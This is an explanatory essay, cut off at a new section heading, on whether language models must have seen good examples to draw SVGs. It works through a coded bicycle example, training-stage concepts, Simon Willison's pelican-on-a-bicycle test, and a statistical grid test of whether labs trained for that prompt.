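# Training data and SVG drawing: must a language model have seen a good example to produce one?

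## What the claim says and how a model writes a drawing as code

A large language model is a program that continues text. It can draw by writing code that describes a picture, usually in a format called Scalable Vector Graphics (SVG). Asked for a bicycle, it writes a list of shapes and coordinates, which a web browser turns into an image. People often say that a model can write a good SVG of something only if a good SVG of that thing was in its training corpus, the huge collection of text, code and images its developers used to build it.

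Whether the claim is true depends heavily on what "good" and "in the training corpus" mean. The most common example is a pelican riding a bicycle. In *Pelicans on a bicycle*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) picked it as an informal test of new models, partly because he was fairly sure no such SVG files existed yet.

### A bicycle in eight lines

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains the standard, describes SVG in W3C's *Scalable Vector Graphics (SVG) 2* (2026) as a language for two-dimensional graphics that builds on XML, a general scheme for marking up text with tags in angle brackets. A photograph file stores a grid of coloured dots. An SVG file stores instructions, and a program has to carry them out before anyone can see a picture. That step is rendering. Here is a complete drawing:

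```
<svg viewBox="0 0 200 150">
  <circle cx="50" cy="110" r="30" fill="none" stroke="black"/>
  <circle cx="150" cy="110" r="30" fill="none" stroke="black"/>
  <polyline points="95,110 50,110 75,70 95,110 130,70 150,110" fill="none" stroke="red"/>
  <polyline points="130,70 75,36 75,60 102,82 95,110" fill="none" stroke="black"/>
  <ellipse cx="75" cy="46" rx="14" ry="24" fill="gray"/>
  <circle cx="75" cy="12" r="10" fill="gray"/>
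</svg>
```

(This works as it stands inside a web page. A separate file also needs a standard declaration in its opening tag.)

Line 1 opens the drawing and sets up a canvas 200 units wide and 150 high. Coordinates start at the top left corner, so a larger second number means lower down. Line 2 draws the rear wheel, a circle with its centre 50 units across and 110 down, a radius of 30, a black outline and no fill. Line 3 puts an identical wheel 100 units to the right. Line 4 draws the frame as connected straight segments that run from the pedals back to the rear hub, up to the seat, down to the pedals again, forward to the handlebars and down to the front hub. Line 5 draws the rider's limbs in one stroke, from the handlebars along the arm to the shoulder, then to the hip, the knee and the pedals. Lines 6 and 7 add a grey body and a grey head, and line 8 closes the drawing.

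The order of the shapes matters because SVG uses what W3C's *Chapter 3*, on rendering, calls a "painters model", in which each shape is drawn on top of whatever is already there. The body comes after the limbs, so it hides the part of the line between shoulder and hip. If lines 5 and 6 were swapped, a black stroke would run down the rider's chest.

The words "wheel" and "rider" appear nowhere in the code. Two circles look like wheels because of their position, and the parts of the picture join only because their coordinates match. The bottom of the body is at 46 + 24 = 70, the height of the seat, and the head ends at 12 + 10 = 22, where the body begins. If the front wheel's centre moves from 150 to 165, the code is still valid, but the fork misses the hub. The need to match coordinates like this may be part of why language models have found SVG hard. *Leveraging Large Language Models for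 Scalable Vector Graphics Processing* (Malashenko, Jarsky and Efimova, 2025) reviews tests in which models of the GPT-4 generation did better with TikZ and Graphviz, two formats with higher-level commands, than with SVG's bare geometry.

### Writing the file one token at a time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce the file above, the model takes the request and everything it has written so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software running the model picks one, usually from among the most probable, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the model produces a token that marks the end. In line 3, after writing that the wheel's centre is 150 across, a capable model gives 110 a high probability for the height, because the other wheel is at 110.

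Ordinary tokens are poorly suited to drawings. According to *RefineSVG* (2026), a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) made for natural language can split a single tag into several pieces and break a decimal number at an arbitrary point. Adding 725 tokens designed for SVG reduced the average length of 1.55 million SVG files from 1,977 tokens to 933. *Hierarchical SVG Tokenization* (2026) adds that a model working with these fragments has trouble inferring where one shape ends and relating coordinates that are far apart in the code. In the eight-line bicycle, the seat's position is in line 4 and the body that rests on it is in line 6. In a file of average length, hundreds of tokens can separate related details like these.

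The model usually does all this without seeing the canvas. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this "blind drawing" in *Render-in-the-Loop*. They tried rendering the unfinished picture after each step and feeding it back to the model. With off-the-shelf models, including Qwen3-VL and GPT-5, this barely helped and sometimes made the drawings worse. It helped only after they trained a model on sequences that alternate code with partial pictures. So a general-purpose model that draws a properly connected bicycle in one pass has kept track of the geometry through the code alone.

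### How training sets the weights

The probabilities come from the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes weights as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a network. A new model's weights are random, and training changes them in stages.

Pretraining is by far the largest stage. The model predicts each token of the corpus from the tokens before it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity that the algorithm pushes down, the loss, is for a text of *n* tokens

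loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ log P(token *i* | tokens 1 to *i* − 1).

Giving the right token a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and giving it 0.01 adds 4.6. The calculation doesn't take into account how the picture looks. If the right number is 110 and each number is a single token, putting probability on 111, which would move a wheel by an invisible amount, adds exactly as much to the sum as putting the same probability on 910, which would move the wheel off the canvas.

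For a sense of scale, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the Allen Institute for AI pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The model was then trained on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and on another 50 to 100 billion for handling long documents. SVG gets into corpora like this mostly by accident. *Empowering LLMs to Understand and Generate Complex Vector Graphics* (Xing, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that it is often mixed into the code of web pages, which leaves models with partial knowledge of the format.

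Next comes post-training, which has two main kinds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers, with the same token-by-token loss. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own attempts, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. *Chart2SVG* (2026) describes a system that redraws images of charts as SVG and is trained in both ways. Imitating tokens does not directly enforce the quality of the rendered picture, so a further stage renders the model's attempts and rewards the better ones. The difference matters to the claim because fine-tuning needs somebody to supply the drawings, while reinforcement learning needs only a way to score them and the model learns from files it produced itself.

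Researchers disagree about how much of a finished model's ability comes from each stage of training. According to the "superficial alignment hypothesis", nearly all of it comes from pretraining, and post-training merely brings it out. Critics have pointed to tasks on which models keep improving through a great deal of post-training. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made the hypothesis measurable by looking for the shortest program, including any data packed into it, that brings a given model up to a given score. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough to get strong performance from a pretrained model. The experiment covered mathematics, translation and following instructions, so its result applies to drawing only by analogy. Still, anyone tracing the source of a good pelican drawing has to search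 the pretraining corpus as well as any examples the developers added later.

### Degrees of exposure

"It was in the training data" can describe very different situations. The table sorts them by how closely the nearest training material resembles the model's drawing.

| Degree of exposure | What the corpus holds, for a pelican on a bicycle |
|---|---|
| Same file | The very SVG that the model writes out |
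| Near copy | That SVG with small differences, such as another colour or a slightly larger beak |
| Same subject | Other SVGs of pelicans on bicycles, in different designs |
| Parts | SVGs of birds and SVGs of bicycles, but never a bird on a bicycle |
| Words or photographs | Articles about pelicans, bicycle manuals, photographs; SVGs only of unrelated things |
| No SVG | Nothing in the SVG format at all |

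"Near copy" needs a careful definition, because two SVG files can show the same picture and share hardly any text. Doubling the canvas and every coordinate in the eight-line bicycle leaves the image the same but changes nearly all the numbers. W3C's *Chapter 9* (2014), on basic shapes, also notes that every circle, line or polygon has an equivalent in SVG's general-purpose path element, so the same wheel can be written as a path instead of a circle. A search for matching text would miss both kinds of copy, so a thorough search has to compare rendered pictures too. Looking only for exact matches is also too narrow because the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports work in which models assembled a memory from several partly overlapping passages, called fuzzy duplicates, none of which need be the complete original.

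The table covers only training. An example that the user pastes into the prompt (an in-context example) can help as much as one seen in training, so a fair test has to leave it out.

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) applies the same kind of grading to chess, comparing positions for which a model had much relevant material with positions for which it had little. Illegal moves became much more frequent as the amount of relevant material fell, although the rules of chess are the same in every position. The quality of drawings could decline in a similar way, so it matters how steeply quality falls from one degree to the next, as well as whether a good drawing is possible at all.

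### Four versions of the claim

Three versions of the claim each draw a line across the table and deny that good drawings ever come from below it.

The *near-copy claim* is that a model can write a good SVG only if its training data included the same file or a near copy. A single good drawing would refute this if someone searched all the training data and found no near copy. Outsiders can do that search for Olmo 3, because its makers publish all of its training data, but not for most commercial models, whose training data is secret.

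The *same-subject claim* is weaker. It allows the model to come up with its own design, but requires the corpus to contain some SVG of the same subject. A good drawing of a subject that no SVG in the corpus shows would refute it, and odd combinations are the natural place to look because there are so many of them. Suppose that a corpus contained one SVG each of 1,000 animals and 100 vehicles. Under the same-subject claim, a model could draw any of the animals on any of the vehicles only if the corpus had 100,000 more files. If separate drawings of the parts suffice, the original 1,100 files are enough.

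That last possibility is the *parts claim*: a model can combine things in new ways, but only things that appeared as SVG in its training data. A good drawing of something that the training data covers only in words or photographs would count against it, as would any good drawing from a model trained without SVG. Anyone testing the claim must first define a part. The claim is substantial if the parts are things like birds and bicycles. But if bare circles and lines count, every drawing consists of familiar parts, and only a good drawing from a model trained without SVG could disprove the claim.

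The weakest version is the *dependence claim*, that what a model can draw depends on its training data. It would be false if, for example, a model whose training data included no birds or bicycles in any form drew the pelican as well as one whose data included thousands. Hardly anybody expects this. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared networks with random weights to pretrained ones and found that only the pretrained ones could perform well on their tasks.

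People arguing about models often switch from one version of the claim to another. Someone may say that a model drew a pelican on a bicycle because its training data contained that picture. Told that there was probably no such picture, they reply that the model had certainly seen bicycles, and then that everything in a model comes from its data. The last statement is true, but it doesn't support the first. People on the other side show that a model drew something that had no matching file in its training data and conclude that examples don't matter, which would follow only if the dependence claim were false.

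### What counts as a good drawing

"A good example" could mean an SVG of the same subject or an SVG of any subject drawn equally well, and a training corpus can contain one without the other. Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, joked that a lab that trained on his published collection of model-made pelicans would get some very weird-looking birds. That collection has plenty of pelicans, but they are poorly drawn. Another corpus could hold a million excellent icons and no pelican. Testing whether a model can draw a subject without an example of it requires a subject that is absent from the corpus. To show that it can draw better than its examples, a model must produce a drawing that beats every SVG in the corpus by the same standard, but the subject can be as ordinary as a house.

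Taste varies, so the standard should consist of things that other people can check. Four will do:

- The code renders, and the shapes land on the canvas.
- The subject is recognisable: someone who has not read the prompt can name it.
- The parts connect where they should. Wheels sit on their hubs and feet reach the pedals.
- The picture matches the prompt. A pelican standing next to a bicycle is not riding it.

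The eight-line drawing crudely passes the first three, but as an answer to the pelican prompt it fails the fourth because the rider has no beak or wings. Models have had much of their trouble with the third. In November 2025, Willison named a pelican by GPT-5 as his favourite, praising the correct shape of the bicycle frame and the long legs that stretched to the pedals. He added that few models had managed even the bicycle.

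Researchers who have thousands of drawings to grade use automatic scores instead. Malashenko and colleagues describe two common ones. The CLIP score estimates how well an image fits a piece of text. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a whole set of generated images with a reference set. Neither directly measures whether a foot reaches a pedal, and FID is not well suited to the question here because it rewards similarity to existing pictures.

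### Copying and generalising

The dispute about drawings reflects two views of what training does. In *AI's Memorization Crisis*, the journalist Alex Reisner (2026) writes that language models "don't 'learn'—they copy". His evidence is that four well-known models had stored large portions of some books and could reproduce long excerpts. AI companies had given the US Copyright Office a different account. The article's text in the AI Incident Database quotes OpenAI's 2023 statement that "models do not store copies of the information that they learn from".

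In a fair version of the copying view, the weights hold the corpus in a compressed and blurry form, not necessarily as whole files, and an answer consists of stored pieces cut to size and joined. The legal scholar Matthew Sag, in *The Fallacy of Compression*, calls this description of models "technically accurate but thoroughly misleading". Taken literally, however, it implies specific results when a model draws a new subject. The model should either fall back on the nearest drawing it has, perhaps an ordinary cyclist with a beak added, or paste fragments together with visible seams. The seams would appear because each fragment keeps the coordinates of its old surroundings, so the bird's legs would end where they did in the bird file and miss the pedals. Quality should drop sharply when there is no near copy, and a patient search should find the sources of the shapes.

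On the generalisation picture, the weights mostly hold patterns that recur across many examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these learned patterns features, and gives the example of a model that has read enough Romantic poetry to produce a new poem in that style. For drawings, the patterns would include that a bicycle's two wheels are the same size and stand on the same ground, that riders sit on seats, and that pelicans have enormous bills. Given a new subject, the model should then work out coordinates that suit the particular arrangement, including legs of the right length. Quality should decline gradually as the geometry gets harder and the parts more obscure. Replacing the pelican with another familiar animal should reduce quality only slightly. *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Castillo, 2026) later made that swap on a larger scale.

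Next-token prediction is compatible with both copying from examples and calculating from general patterns. The model may give 110 a high probability in line 3 because a training file had that number in the same place, or because it learned that wheels share a ground line. The output looks the same either way. Bad drawings don't settle the question either, since badly combined copies and calculation errors can both leave a foot hanging in the air. To use a drawing as evidence, we also need to know what the closest training material was.

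A single explanation need not cover everything a model does. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) notes that image generators that reproduce near-exact copies of some training pictures also make pictures that appear nowhere in their training data. The thesis treats memorisation as the basis for generalisation, whereas older learning theory treated the two as opposites. A model could reproduce the code of a popular icon from memory and then, in its next answer, work out where a pelican's feet should go.

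## The pelican on a bicycle and 47 variations of it

On 25 October 2024, Simon Willison reported sending the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle" to 16 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The prompt was a test because he believed no such SVG existed yet. He could not search the companies' training data, so this was a guess, though a sensible one. If he was right, the models had at best seen separate SVGs of birds and bicycles, and had to combine the two themselves.

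The idea of a pelican on a bicycle is older than the prompt. In *pelican-riding-a-bicycle*, his running collection of posts on the test, Willison reports a reader's discovery that a cartoon pelican rides a real bicycle in the 1988 film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*. A training corpus could have included a still or a description of that scene without including an SVG of it.

The first drawings were poor. Willison showed two from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one, the bicycle is two circles with a triangle between them, and the bird is a grey oval with a round head, a yellow banana-shaped beak and two legs that dangle in the air. The code rendered, and the subject was just about recognisable.

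### Two years of pelicans

Willison kept running the prompt as new models came out. In November 2025 he still found the best results laughable, apart from his favourite, which came from GPT-5.

Three months later, in *Gemini 3 Deep Think* (2026), Willison called that Google model's pelican probably the best he had seen. The picture shows a white bird riding a cyan bicycle along a beach at sunset, with one wing on the handlebars and an orange foot pressing on a pedal. He then tried a harder prompt, which asked for a California brown pelican in full breeding plumage, clearly pedalling a bicycle with spokes and a correctly shaped frame. The bicycle came out well, but the bird looked like a cross between a pelican and a frigatebird, according to the model's own description of the picture.

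Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later and took 324 seconds to answer. Willison, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), was pleased to see one leg on each side of the frame, a detail that most models get wrong. For the harder prompt, the model wrote comments in its code describing the intended plumage, such as a chestnut nape and a pouch shading from red to olive.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September. In *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting*, Willison (2026) compared it with three previous-generation models. Even the best pelican by GPT-5.6 Sol was "pretty clearly a bunch of abstract shapes", and all of Astra's looked better. But Astra reliably drew the legs on both sides of the frame only at its highest setting. Google's Gemini 4 models arrived in October and November. Willison noted that the drawing by the first, Gemini 4 Argon, had an accurate frame, spokes, a good beak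 and pouch, and feet touching the pedals on either side. It meets all four standards for a good drawing.

These are one man's opinions of a few pictures per model, and pictures from the same model vary. When Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, a user posted an impressive pelican on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Another user tried it, got a very different picture and asked what was wrong with their Gemini.

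### The same model with more time to think

Many current models write out some working before they answer, and the user can choose how much. A model's training data and weights are the same at every setting, so any difference between drawings made at different settings must come from the working or from chance.

Reasoning can make a large difference to the drawing. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the cheapest model in its family, used 2,996 tokens at its lowest setting and drew a plain white pelican on a thin bicycle, with a single green line for the ground. At its highest setting, it used 31,477 tokens and drew the pelican riding along a sandy beach with a fish in its basket. Willison thought this drawing was competitive with a more expensive model's. Qwen 3.8 27B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop, used 22,276 reasoning tokens and drew a bicycle with the right frame and a bird with a leg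 on each side. With reasoning switched off, it drew a misshapen frame and feet that missed the pedals.

If these models were writing out a stored drawing, it's hard to see why they would need so much preparation. The excerpts of reasoning that Willison published also read more like geometry than recall. In one, from Claude Fable 5.1, the beak at the point (484, 84) would run into the bird's helmet, so the next step makes the helmet smaller. In another, Claude Opus 5.5 checks that a shin comes out at roughly 95.2 units long. (Opus never delivered the drawing. Both times Willison tried the top setting, it reached its limit of 128,000 tokens while still planning.)

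This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the excerpts are summaries and may not match the computation that produced the picture. A defender of the copying view could also reply that a model needs time to adjust stored pieces to fit. But that concedes much of the argument, since a pelican's leg recalculated to reach a particular pedal is no longer a near copy, even if the outline of the foot came from a file.

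### How fame spoils the test

Willison's guess concerned October 2024. Since then, he has published examples himself by testing new models in public. At one count, his tag page for the prompt listed 159 posts, and many of his posts link to the full code of the answers. In March 2026, for example, he posted the exact prompt on the code-sharing site GitHub, followed by the SVG that a small Gemini model had written in reply (simonw, 2026). A page like that would be a worked example of the task if it were in a training corpus.

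The Pelicans Riding Bicycles Enthusiasts Club, a mock standards body, accepts submissions and has published seven SVG "specimens", including a pelican in a leather jacket on a mountain bike and another in space. On Hacker News, its creator invited readers to help build "the ideal training set" for pelicans on bicycles.

Models have started to recognise the prompt. In 2025, a small Qwen model's reasoning included the guess that the user "might be a kid playing with words". By September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 was describing the prompt as "a classic test request", and a few weeks later Claude Haiku 5.5 identified it in its reasoning as the classic pelican-on-bicycle SVG test. Text about the test was almost certainly in the training data of both Claude models, but it is unclear whether any useful drawings came with it. One commenter on Hacker News argued that a few forum threads are too small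 a part of a corpus to make a difference, and that reinforcement learning on tasks a lab deliberately selects matters much more.

Willison's joke about the weird-looking birds in his collection was fair in 2025. The collection now includes drawings by Astra and Gemini 4, so a model trained on it would have some good examples to imitate.

A lab can also work on drawing directly. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* announcement advertised the model's ability to make animated SVGs from a text prompt. In October, Willison wrote that Google's was the only lab whose staff he knew to have "invested in SVG specifically", and linked to a post by one of them. That could mean training on example files, rewarding better pictures, or both. It doesn't have to involve any pelicans, and it is hardly cheating, since people want SVGs. But it makes a good pelican from Gemini weak evidence about what a model can draw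 without being trained to draw.

The link between pelicans and general ability has also weakened. For about a year, models that were better at other things tended to draw better pelicans. In July 2026 Willison wrote that he was losing faith in the correlation, and a commenter on Hacker News pointed out that weaker models were now drawing better pelicans than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. If drawing improves independently of general ability, somebody may well be training models for it.

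### Would a cheating lab get caught?

Willison had answered the suspicion of cheating in November 2025. He said that if a model ever drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would test it on "all manner of creatures riding all sorts of transportation devices". If those drawings were notably worse, the cheating would be obvious. He also quoted Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI as saying "we do not hill climb on svg art". To hill climb is to keep adjusting a model to raise a particular score. The denial covers all SVG art, but it comes from one employee of one company, ten months before GPT-6 Astra.

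The argument works against a lab that trains only on pelicans and bicycles. But as a Hacker News commenter noted, any researcher who wanted to game the test would train on randomly chosen animals and vehicles. The model would then do well on Willison's other creatures too.

A similar ambiguity arose with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jeff Dean, who leads Gemini at Google, shared a video of an animated pelican on a bicycle, along with a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car, an ostrich on roller skates, a turtle doing a skateboard trick and a dachshund driving a stretch limousine. Willison was delighted. The model seems to have passed his test, but a team that had trained on animals using vehicles would produce the same sort of video, and Google chose which clips to show.

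Prompts further from the original are more informative. *LLM SVG Generation Benchmark* (Willison, 2025) describes a project by Tom Gally, who gave nine models 30 prompts such as "an octopus operating a pipe organ". For a butterfly inspecting a steam engine, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview drew the best engine and put the insect in the air close to its funnel. The engine by DeepSeek V3.2-Exp was little more than a brown capsule in mid-air, and its butterfly looked as if it might be burning. So at least one model could draw a strange scene with no riding in it, months before the excellent pelicans of 2026. Willison has since added his own strange prompt for recent models, an armadillo in fishnet tights jaywalking on Mars.

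But another Hacker News commenter had asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for a simple cartoon knife to use as a map icon, and found all the results quite bad. The commenter asked how a model could manage the complicated pelican and fail at the knife unless the pelican was in its training data. A lack of examples alone can't explain the difference, because knives are a common subject for icons. The knife should have been easier for a model that needed only a good example to draw well.

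### Forty-eight prompts and 1,008 drawings

Willison described his own checks on other animals as random spot checks. In July 2026 Castillo ran a systematic test for about $80. He combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat) to make 48 prompts, worded almost exactly like the original. Seven models from seven labs each drew every prompt three times, for a total of 1,008 drawings.

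If the code didn't render, Castillo had the model try again, which took only 11 retries in the whole experiment. GPT-5.6 Luna then scored each picture from 1 to 5 on the animal, the vehicle and how well the action made sense. The average of the three is the judge score. A second model recorded which way the subject faced and listed whatever else it detected in the scene.

A lab that had trained on Willison's prompt ought to draw unusually good pelicans, unusually good bicycles, or at least an unusually good pelican on a bicycle. Castillo first looked through the pictures and found nothing striking. The average marks looked no more suspicious:

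- Pelicans came sixth of the eight animals. All seven labs drew better cats, whales and raccoons.
- Bicycles came fifth of the six vehicles, almost level with planes.
- The pelican on a bicycle came 42nd of the 48 combinations.

The planes did badly partly because the word "plane" is ambiguous. Several models drew a flat surface with the animal standing on it, and in 25 of the 168 plane pictures the second model found no vehicle. The word "bicycle" has no such ambiguity, but the judge reported a missing or disconnected wheel, frame, seat, pedal or handlebar in two thirds of the bicycle pictures. So the models of July 2026 usually failed one of the four standards, that the parts should connect, even on the most famous vehicle in the grid.

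These rankings contradict the claim that the pelican on a bicycle was the only thing models could draw. They can't show whether a lab trained for it, because a bicycle is harder to draw than a skateboard, and a model trained on bicycles for months could still draw skateboards better.

### Taking difficulty into account

To deal with this, Castillo fitted a regression, a calculation that splits each score into several contributions. In words, it is

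score = the lab's general level + the difficulty of that animal on that vehicle + the lab's pelican effect + the lab's bicycle effect + the lab's pairing effect + chance.

A lab's pelican effect applies to its pelicans on any vehicle, its bicycle effect applies to any animal on a bicycle, and its pairing effect applies only to the pelican on a bicycle. Statisticians call these interaction terms because they let the effect of the subject differ from lab to lab. An example with invented numbers shows how they work.

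| Prompt (all scores invented) | Average lab | Lab X | Lab X's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on a boat | 4.2 | 4.4 | +0.2 |
| Pelican on a boat | 3.8 | 4.1 | +0.3 |
| Cat on a bicycle | 3.6 | 3.8 | +0.2 |
| Pelican on a bicycle | 3.2 | 4.0 | +0.8 |

Lab X is a little better than average at everything, with a lead of 0.2 on the cat on a boat. Its lead on the pelican on a boat is 0.3, so its pelican effect is 0.1. Its lead on the cat on a bicycle is the usual 0.2, so its bicycle effect is zero. We would therefore expect it to lead by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.3 on the pelican on a bicycle, but it leads by 0.8. The remaining 0.5 is the pairing effect, and it would be a good reason to ask Lab X about that result.

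Lab X's pelican on a bicycle scores 4.0, lower than its own cat on a boat, so the boost is visible only in comparison with other labs' scores on the same pelican prompt.

The real results were much duller:

| Effect | Range or largest value, in judge points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Pelican | −0.11 to +0.14 | 0.25 or higher for every lab |
| Bicycle | −0.18 (Grok 4.5) to +0.27 (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 0.11 for Grok, 0.022 for Gemini |
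| Pairing | Largest boost +0.35 (GLM-5.2) | 0.12 |

A p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if the true effect were zero. Only Gemini's estimate for bicycles had a p-value below 0.05, the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

But there were 21 estimates, three for each of seven labs. Even if no lab had trained for anything, each estimate would have a 5% chance of falling below the line, so Castillo should expect about one false alarm (21 × 0.05), and he found one result below the line. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or about two in three. The usual correction for running this many tests lowers the line to 0.05/21 ≈ 0.002, and Gemini's 0.022 is well above that.

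The one exception is a little suspicious because it comes from the lab known for its work on SVG. But the effect concerns bicycles under all eight animals. If it is real, Gemini is slightly better at drawing bicycles, as we'd hope from a lab that had worked on drawing. It had no significant extra boost for pelicans on bicycles.

### Facing right, with a scarf

Good marks are one possible sign of training on the prompt, and similarity between the models' drawings is another. If the models were all reproducing one memorized picture, their drawings should share its details. They do share one detail, since all 21 pelicans on bicycles, three from each lab, face right. No other combination in Castillo's grid had every drawing facing the same way.

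That is weaker evidence than it seems, because 60% of all 1,008 drawings face right. So do 78% of the pelicans and 81% of the bicycle pictures, because both subjects are hard to draw from the front and models prefer a side view. If pelicans and bicycles each raise the odds of facing right by their own factor, a pelican on a bicycle would face right about 91% of the time, and all 21 drawings would do so about one time in seven. This calculation is rough, since three drawings by the same model aren't really independent. But other combinations came close, including the pelican on a scooter and the antelope on a scooter, each with 20 of 21 drawings facing right.

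Models plausibly picked up this habit from ordinary pictures of bicycles. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that a bicycle's chain is on its right-hand side, so people usually photograph or draw that side, and the bicycle then faces right. Models don't always follow the habit, since Willison describes two of Claude Fable 5.1's pelicans as riding to the left.

The accessories are harder to explain. Willison's prompt doesn't mention clothing or food, yet certain items kept turning up through 2026.

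| Model, with month in 2026 | Head | Neck | Basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, February | Cap, worn backwards | Scarf | Fish |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February | Baseball cap | Scarf | Fish |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August (high setting) | Nothing | Nothing | Fish |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, August | Captain's hat | Spotted scarf | Fish |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September (top setting) | Blue hat | Nothing | Fish |
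| Gemini 4 Argon, October (high setting) | Red cap | Striped scarf | Fish |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November (high setting) | Sailor hat | Nothing | Fish |

GPT-6 Astra repeatedly drew the bird with a red neckerchief. Such resemblances between one company's models are easy to understand, because successive models probably share much of their training data. Resemblances between different companies' models could mean that later models trained on earlier models' pelicans, which were widespread online by then. They could also arise because a fish is the obvious thing for a pelican to carry and a basket is the obvious place to carry it on a bicycle.

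Castillo's results favour the second explanation, at least for the models he tested. Every combination had its own recurring details. All the flamingos on boats came with a sun, 38% of the otters on planes wore scarves, and 38% of the cats on bicycles had a basket. There are no famous collections of otters on planes for a model to have memorised. Models seem to add whatever goes with the subject, and the otters' scarves apparently come from the image of an old-fashioned aviator.

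These things also appear as optional extras in the reasoning excerpts. Claude Fable 5.1 considers a scarf or a cap and leans towards leaving both out, and Tencent's Hy4 considers sunglasses and rejects them. Gemini 4 Hydrogen adds the basket and the fish only when it has more time to work. Published pelicans may still have had some influence, but whole scenes copied from memory should vary less.

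The most common mistake also suggests that the drawings probably aren't copies of good human work. Models often put both of the pelican's legs on the near side of the frame, which a competent illustrator wouldn't do. The drawings could be copies of other models' pelicans, which have the same fault.

### What the grid would miss

Castillo acknowledges the limits of his test. His confidence intervals, the ranges within which the true effects plausibly lie, extend about 0.6 points either way on average. Some must be narrower, because Gemini's +0.27 for bicycles was distinguishable from zero. The pairing effect, which is most directly tied to the famous prompt, depends on only three drawings of a pelican on a bicycle from each lab. The test could easily have missed Lab X's hypothetical boost of 0.5.

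A larger problem is that the regression compares each lab with the average lab, so it can't detect the effect of training that all the labs share. Suppose all seven had trained on pelicans riding bicycles, and all had gained half a point. In the invented table, the average score in the last row would rise from 3.2 to 3.7 and Lab X's from 4.0 to 4.5. Lab X's lead would still be 0.8, and every effect would be the same as before. The shared gain would show up only in the difficulty term, making a pelican on a bicycle look easier to draw than it is.

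To look for an effect of shared training, we return to the raw ranking, where the pelican on a bicycle came 42nd. Pelicans ranked sixth of eight animals, and bicycles fifth of six vehicles. If a drawing's score depended only on how hard its animal and vehicle were, the 29 other combinations with an animal and a vehicle at least as easy should score at least as well, and the five with both at least as hard should score no better. Ignoring ties, that would put the pelican on a bicycle between 30th and 43rd. Its actual place is near the bottom of that range, so there is no sign that the labs as a group had specifically improved it.

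This isn't proof. The animal and vehicle rankings use separate marks, while the ranking of combinations also counts the action. Without training on it, the pelican on a bicycle might have come last. The raw ranking also relies heavily on a single judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, which Castillo never checked for consistency. If it marks pelicans harshly, it does so for every lab, which makes little difference to comparisons between labs but lowers pelicans in the overall ranking. Even so, a large boost shared by all the labs would have gone unnoticed only if an equally large handicap had offset it.

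Broader training would not show up in either calculation. If a lab had practised SVGs of every kind, or animals on vehicles in general, all 48 of its scores would rise together. The regression would count this as a higher general level, so the lab would simply look good at drawing. Castillo thinks this is the most likely explanation for Google, and perhaps for other labs that have been less open about it. His experiment also predates GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, so it doesn't show whether they draw the variations as well as their much better pelicans.

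### Which versions of the claim survive

The *near-copy claim* is hard to defend, because it requires each lab's corpus to have held near copies of the better drawings all over the grid, from cats on boats to whales on scooters. It isn't strictly refuted, since nobody outside the companies has searched those corpora. But if labs had simply slipped some pelicans on bicycles into the training data and the models were now reproducing them, there should be a peak at one point in the grid, and Castillo found none.

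A better defence of the *same-subject claim* is that labs trained on a huge variety of animals on vehicles, so every prompt in the grid might have had an example. This defence depends on where the drawings came from. If an earlier model made them, then that model drew a whale on a scooter, and we have to ask whether it had seen an example. If they were the model's own attempts during reinforcement learning, nobody gave it an example to copy. The claim is safe only if people drew the pictures, whether or not they drew them for the labs. One Hacker News commenter enjoyed imagining a worker whose job was to produce thousands of animals on different modes of transport. This is possible, but there is no evidence of it.

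The grid doesn't test the *parts claim*, because it never requires models to draw a thing they have only read about. Cats, whales, boats and bicycles are all ordinary subjects for SVG files, and any large corpus probably has plenty of each. The grid shows that models can combine familiar things, though many of the pedals and handlebars are loose. A cleaner test of new combinations needs a training set that somebody has checked, as in experiments that deliberately exclude certain pairings.

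If anything, the *dependence claim* is stronger, because the models have learned which side of a bicycle people prefer to see, and the newest ones can recognize a classic test.

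## How much models copy: searches of training data and word-for-word recall

Castillo's test compared labs, but it couldn't show what was in their training data. With an open corpus such as Olmo 3's, anyone can search for the source of a model's output. Another method is to take a text that was probably in a model's training data and check whether the model can recite it. Both methods have revealed copying, though most of the evidence concerns prose rather than drawings.

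### SVG files in public code

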